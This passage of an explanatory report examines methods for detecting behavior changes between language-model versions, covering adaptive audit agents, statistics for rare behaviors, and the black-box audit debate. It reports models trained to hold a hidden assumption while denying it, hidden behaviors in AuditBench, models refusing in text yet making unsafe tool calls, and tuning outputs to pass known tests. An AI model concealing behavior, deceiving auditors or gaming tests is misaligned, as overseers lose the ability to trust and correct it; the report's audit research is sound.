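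The comparison somewhat favored the agent with two models. That agent received twice as many answers per request, and the scoring excluded real oddities that the team had not planted. But an auditor who wants to know what changed would also disregard those oddities.

The main practical limitation is that both versions must still be running, because the agent writes new prompts and a stored reference sample contains answers only to the prompts the auditor already sent. These agents therefore suit announced releases where the provider keeps the old version available for a while. After a silent change, an agent can query only the new version, and can compare its answers with the old version's only on the stored prompts.

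### Adaptive and fixed prompts on the same budget

Google DeepMind's team did not run a fixed prompt set on the same pairs, so its results cannot show how much the agent gained by choosing its own prompts. Madras and colleagues provide better evidence, although they searched for patterns in single models. The table compares their five search methods that did not use a statistical test, all of which had the same number of queries. It gives the average number of patterns per run that new queries confirmed and the estimated share of reported patterns that were false.

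| Search method | Confirmed, text | False, text | Confirmed, images | False, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about its own habits | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Fixed list of topics, one answer each | 1.3 | 70% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Fixed list of topics, several answers each | 2.2 | 63% | 2.6 | 59% |
| Adaptive search for edge cases | 3.1 | 45% | 3.7 | 51% |
| Adaptive agent with a research log | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |

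On the text tasks, the agent with a research log found about three times as many real patterns as the simplest fixed search, and a much smaller share of its reports were false. On the image tasks, both adaptive methods beat the fixed lists, but asking the model about its habits worked just as well. Adaptive prompts seem to help, but how much depends on the task.

The share of the logging agent's reported patterns that were false also depended on which model did the searching. On the task about French and English recipes, 19% were false with a Gemini model, 31% with a GPT model and 45% with a Claude model. The order reversed in the search for edge cases, where 83% were false with Gemini, 75% with GPT and 8% with Claude.

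### Why the agent has no fixed false-alarm rate

The procedure does not enforce the 5% significance level mentioned in Google DeepMind's instructions. The agent chooses each prompt after seeing earlier answers, and it decides what counts as confirmation and when to stop.

Some traits will differ by chance even between identical models, and testing each suspected difference on one more prompt would eliminate most of these flukes. The agent's instructions include such tests, which is probably why it rarely reported a difference when the team gave it two identical models. But if a suspected difference fails the test, the agent can narrow it to the cases that worked and try again. Each revision is another opportunity for a chance difference to pass, and the number of revisions depends on the models' answers.

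An auditor can still measure the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure with A/A comparisons, as the team did, but 50 runs give only a rough estimate. Even if none had produced a false finding, the true rate could have been almost 6%, and at that rate 50 runs on another pair would produce about three. Picking the most interesting findings afterwards may make this worse, since a fluke can look more surprising than a real difference.

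A measured rate also applies only to one agent with one set of instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context it receives. It analyzes each pairing of auditor and target separately, because both shape the conversation. Google DeepMind's agent avoids part of this problem by sending every prompt to both models. If a separate agent tested each version, the agents might ask different questions, and their reports could differ even if the versions were the same.

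A/A comparisons also can't expose wrong descriptions of real differences, because the models they compare are identical. When two versions do differ, an agent can notice the difference but misidentify what triggers it.

### A fresh sample after the search

Testing the agent's final claim once on new answers restores a known false-alarm rate no matter how many ideas the agent tried, as it does for hypotheses from a fixed prompt set. The auditor has to fix the prompts, the number of answers and the scoring rule before collecting the new answers.

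To test the Elias Thorne finding, the auditor could list 40 professions the agent had not tried and ask both versions for one story about each. If the name appeared in six of the new version's stories and none of the old version's, the two-sided p-value would be about 3%. This test would not show whether the name also appears in other kinds of stories, since all the prompts would still have the form the agent chose.

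This planned test would be needed even if a separate agent did the check, as Google DeepMind's team proposes. If that agent could also choose its own prompts and when to stop, its error rate would still be unknown.

For Madras and colleagues' logging agent, reserving half of the queries for such a test cut the share of false patterns from 27% to 2% on the text tasks and from 53% to 10% on the image tasks. The number of confirmed patterns per run also fell, from 4.0 to 3.0 on text and from 3.5 to 2.4 on images.

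The paper's own method, DISCO, tests claims during the search instead of afterwards. An agent states a hypothesis and collects a batch of new answers to test it. The method converts the resulting p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's earlier e-values, as in testing by betting. The agent can then continue with the same hypothesis or try another, but it has to stop testing a hypothesis after three batches, or sooner if the accumulated e-value reaches 50. In one version, the agent sees only a rough grade of the evidence for each hypothesis, not the answers themselves, which limits how much the results can influence its choices. DISCO confirmed about seven patterns per run on both text and images, and an estimated 1% or less of its reported patterns were false.

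Madras and colleagues used DISCO only on single models, so comparing two versions with it would need a different test. They also leave open how to handle a hypothesis that the agent rewords after seeing the results.

### A guessing game with hidden labels

An auditor who only needs to know whether two versions differ can let the agent write any prompts and still have an exact test. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a game in which one model questions an unknown partner. The partner is equally likely to be a copy of the questioner or another model told to imitate it, and the questioner has to guess which. The questioners relied partly on style and partly on science and logic problems.

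To adapt the game, the auditor could first let an agent study both versions, knowing which is which. A program then flips a coin and connects the agent to one version without revealing which. The agent asks as many questions as it wants, then guesses which version it is talking to. If the versions are identical, the answers contain no information about the coin, so every guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the agent asks and whenever it stops.

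In 50 games with a new coin flip each time, 32 correct guesses would give a p-value of about 3%. An agent whose true accuracy is 70% would reach this score in about 86% of such tests. The auditor could not tell from a high score what the agent had recognized, and would still have to test any description separately. A score near 50% would show only that this agent, with these questions, could not tell the versions apart.

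## Which changes are likely to be missed?

Most of the changes in the experiments so far affected many answers, but a serious change may affect very few. If a new version gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 responses, a service that answers a million requests a day will give it about 1,000 times a day. An auditor who collects 500 responses has a 61% chance of seeing no example.

### How many responses a rare behavior takes

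Let $p$ be the rate of the behavior and $n$ the number of independent responses. The probability that none of them shows the behavior is $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the auditor needs

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a behavior that occurs in one of every thousand responses, it gives about 3,000 responses.

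Doctors use the same formula in reverse, to estimate how common a complication could be when they have not yet seen it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper 95% limit on its rate as $3/n$ after $n$ patients without a case. Likewise, if none of 500 responses contains dangerous advice, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

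One dangerous answer from the new version does not establish a change, because the old version may have given such answers too. To compare rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the two-sided 5% level, the auditor reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that cutoff, or 2.80 in total. Solving for the number of responses from each version gives

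$$n=\frac{2.80^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 responses per version, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. A behavior that the old version never shows takes fewer responses to detect, but can still take thousands. With equal samples, the auditor needs at least six cases from the new version and none from the old one to get a p-value below 0.05. If the new version shows the behavior at a rate of one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 7,900 responses per version for an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases.

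Nobody reads that many answers by hand, so a judge has to label them, and its errors matter more when the behavior is rare. If the judge recognizes every true case but also flags 1% of the harmless answers, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% looks like a rise from 1.1% to 1.2%, and detecting it takes about 180,000 responses per version. If a person checks the flagged answers and discards the mistakes, 23,500 responses per version are enough again, and the person has to read fewer than 300 for each version.

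These figures assume independent responses. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always brings out the behavior and the rest never do. An auditor who sends 30 prompts 100 times each collects 3,000 responses but has only a 3% chance of including such a prompt. Sending 3,000 different prompts once each raises the chance to 95%.

Repeated sampling can still help to predict rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behavior. The paper reports that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two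 more tenfold increases would bring it to about −1.8, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time.

Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast how likely a model was to comply with the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous instructions, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. However, they mostly used token probabilities, and a black-box auditor would need millions of responses to measure a probability of one in a million. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' requests.

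### The model that assumed its user was a woman

Test prompts often do not resemble the requests that would reveal a change. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user is a woman. They used 500 first-person questions, on subjects such as health and lifestyle, whose answers always depended on the user's gender. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples and trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. On two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the altered model did about as well as the original did when told the gender.

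Kempf and colleagues compared this model with the original on 1,000 WildChat prompts. Neither their language-model pipeline nor the reader method found the assumption about gender. Both methods did find real side effects of the training: the altered model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself. The pipeline also found a third side effect, that the model invented facts.

Google DeepMind's agent, which wrote its own prompts, missed the assumption too. It reported that the altered model answered in single paragraphs, gave code without formatting, and no longer identified itself as an AI when offering support in safety-critical situations. Several of these differences seemed real when the team checked them.

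Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The model did assume the user was a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But another model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as well suited to revealing the assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models. Each model assumed the user was a woman in fewer than 7% of its answers, with no significant difference between the two. The result was the same for 513 highly rated prompts chosen from nearly 20,000.

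The judge was unreliable as well. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women". The judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

Google DeepMind's team suspects that training did general damage to the test model, which was easier to notice than the intended behavior. Both explanations can be true. Kempf and colleagues' counts are strong evidence that a sample of ordinary conversations was very unlikely to reveal the assumption. They explain the agent's failure less well, because the agent could have asked about wedding clothes. But it had at most ten turns, and the side effects were visible in many kinds of answers, so it probably settled on those.

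Real releases often change formatting and length too, and an agent may report those changes and stop looking for others, so a better test model would not remove this difficulty. An auditor could run the agent again with instructions to ignore the differences it has already found.

### Long conversations, tools and specialist subjects

Most of the comparisons so far used one message and one written reply, but a model's behavior can change over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites research in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its specified personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's replies in longer conversations with its own replies to equivalent single messages, and concludes that conversational ability needs to be evaluated separately. An update could therefore change later replies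 while leaving first replies much the same.

Testing later replies requires generating all the earlier ones. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% in how often a behavior appears in the tenth reply, an auditor needs about 2,300 conversations per version, or about 23,000 replies. The auditor can generate far fewer replies by giving both versions the same prewritten conversation and comparing only the next reply. This also keeps the conversations from diverging, but it misses changes that build up through the model's own earlier replies.

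Models connected to tools can do harm even when their text looks safe. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matching harmful requests with and without tools for tasks such as placing trades or changing grades. A program checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

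In chat, Llama 3.1 70B refused 76% of the harmful requests and Qwen3-14B refused 75%, so a comparison of refusals would have found almost no difference. With tools, Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of the requests and Qwen on 54%. The requests used with tools named specific tools, so wording may explain part of the gap between chat and tool use. Both models received the same requests, so wording doesn't explain the gap between them.

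Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. An auditor who read only the text would have recorded a refusal. For models that use tools, the auditor should give both versions simulated tools and compare the calls, including the details each version fills in.

Changes in specialist subjects can be easy to miss in an overall average. Suppose 1% of requests concern drug doses, and an update raises their refusal rate from 10% to 30%. About 60 such prompts are enough to detect the change with 80% power. A random sample would need about 6,000 prompts to include that many, and the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The auditor should collect enough prompts on each important subject and analyze each subject separately. To estimate the overall rate,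 they can weight each subject's rate by its share of real requests.

### When a larger sample helps

Whether more data would help depends on why the auditor missed the change.

| Why the auditor missed it | More answers to the same prompts | More prompts from the same source | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rare on every prompt | Helps | Helps | None needed |
| It is common on a few unusual prompts | Does not help | Helps if the source contains such prompts | Prompts on the relevant subject |
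| It appears only with tools or late in a conversation | Does not help | Does not help | Tests under those conditions |
| The test statistic ignores it | Does not help | Does not help | A different kernel or feature |
| The judge does not recognize it | Does not help | Does not help | Answers labeled by people |
| Variation between sessions hides it | Does not help | Does not help | Samples from more sessions |

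In the Gemma case, 11,400 answers from each model to the 57 most suitable prompts were not enough to reveal the assumption. More answers help only slowly when a statistic is barely sensitive to a change, as the Hamming test was with 16-bit weights. Random sampling can also fail when behavior depends on an unknown trigger or when a provider treats test queries differently. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk from a sufficiently rare trigger.

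### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests based only on a model's outputs are inherently liable to miss problems. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones are relevant, and their choice biases the results. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but without further assumptions it can't guarantee that none does. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

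An auditor who has the model's weights can use its internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, and can fine-tune it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documentation, training data and the developer's test results.

One of their examples, which resembles the Gemma case, is testing whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. A white-box auditor could check whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal activations if a user has said they are liberal or conservative. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander. In the Gemma model, Cywiński and colleagues found strong internal signals related to women while the model denied knowing the user's gender.

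The main reply is that comparing outputs is practical because it requires no cooperation from the provider. Kempf and colleagues note that it works on closed models and across companies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

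White-box access to a model also would not reveal a fault in the software around it. Anthropic had full access to Claude Code in the spring of 2026, yet neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the faults at first. The company took more than a week to find the cause of the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much different tools help an agent identify hidden behaviors. They trained each of 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool, in which another model wrote varied passages for the audited model to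 continue as plain text. None of the tools that used the model's internals did as well. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

With current tools, then, access to a model's internals does not ensure a better audit. But the study doesn't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough. The best tool bypassed the chat format, which many chat services don't let users do, and with ordinary chat the agent failed in almost two-thirds of runs. The agent did not have access to the unaltered model, and comparing the two would probably have helped. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even when they had summaries that described it directly.

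Casper and colleagues' objection applies mainly to negative results. Kempf and colleagues accept much of it, and say their methods need more testing before they can be used as standalone safety audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest, "limited assurance", as the minimum for frontier AI. An audit at this level typically takes a few weeks and costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not intentional concealment. Even at this level, auditors get several versions of the model, its token scores and the ability to turn off safety filters. A customer comparing answers through a public API can't count on having any of these. White-box access to all models begins at the third level. The paper also calls for continuous automated monitoring of API behavior, because it can change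 too quickly for periodic audits to track.
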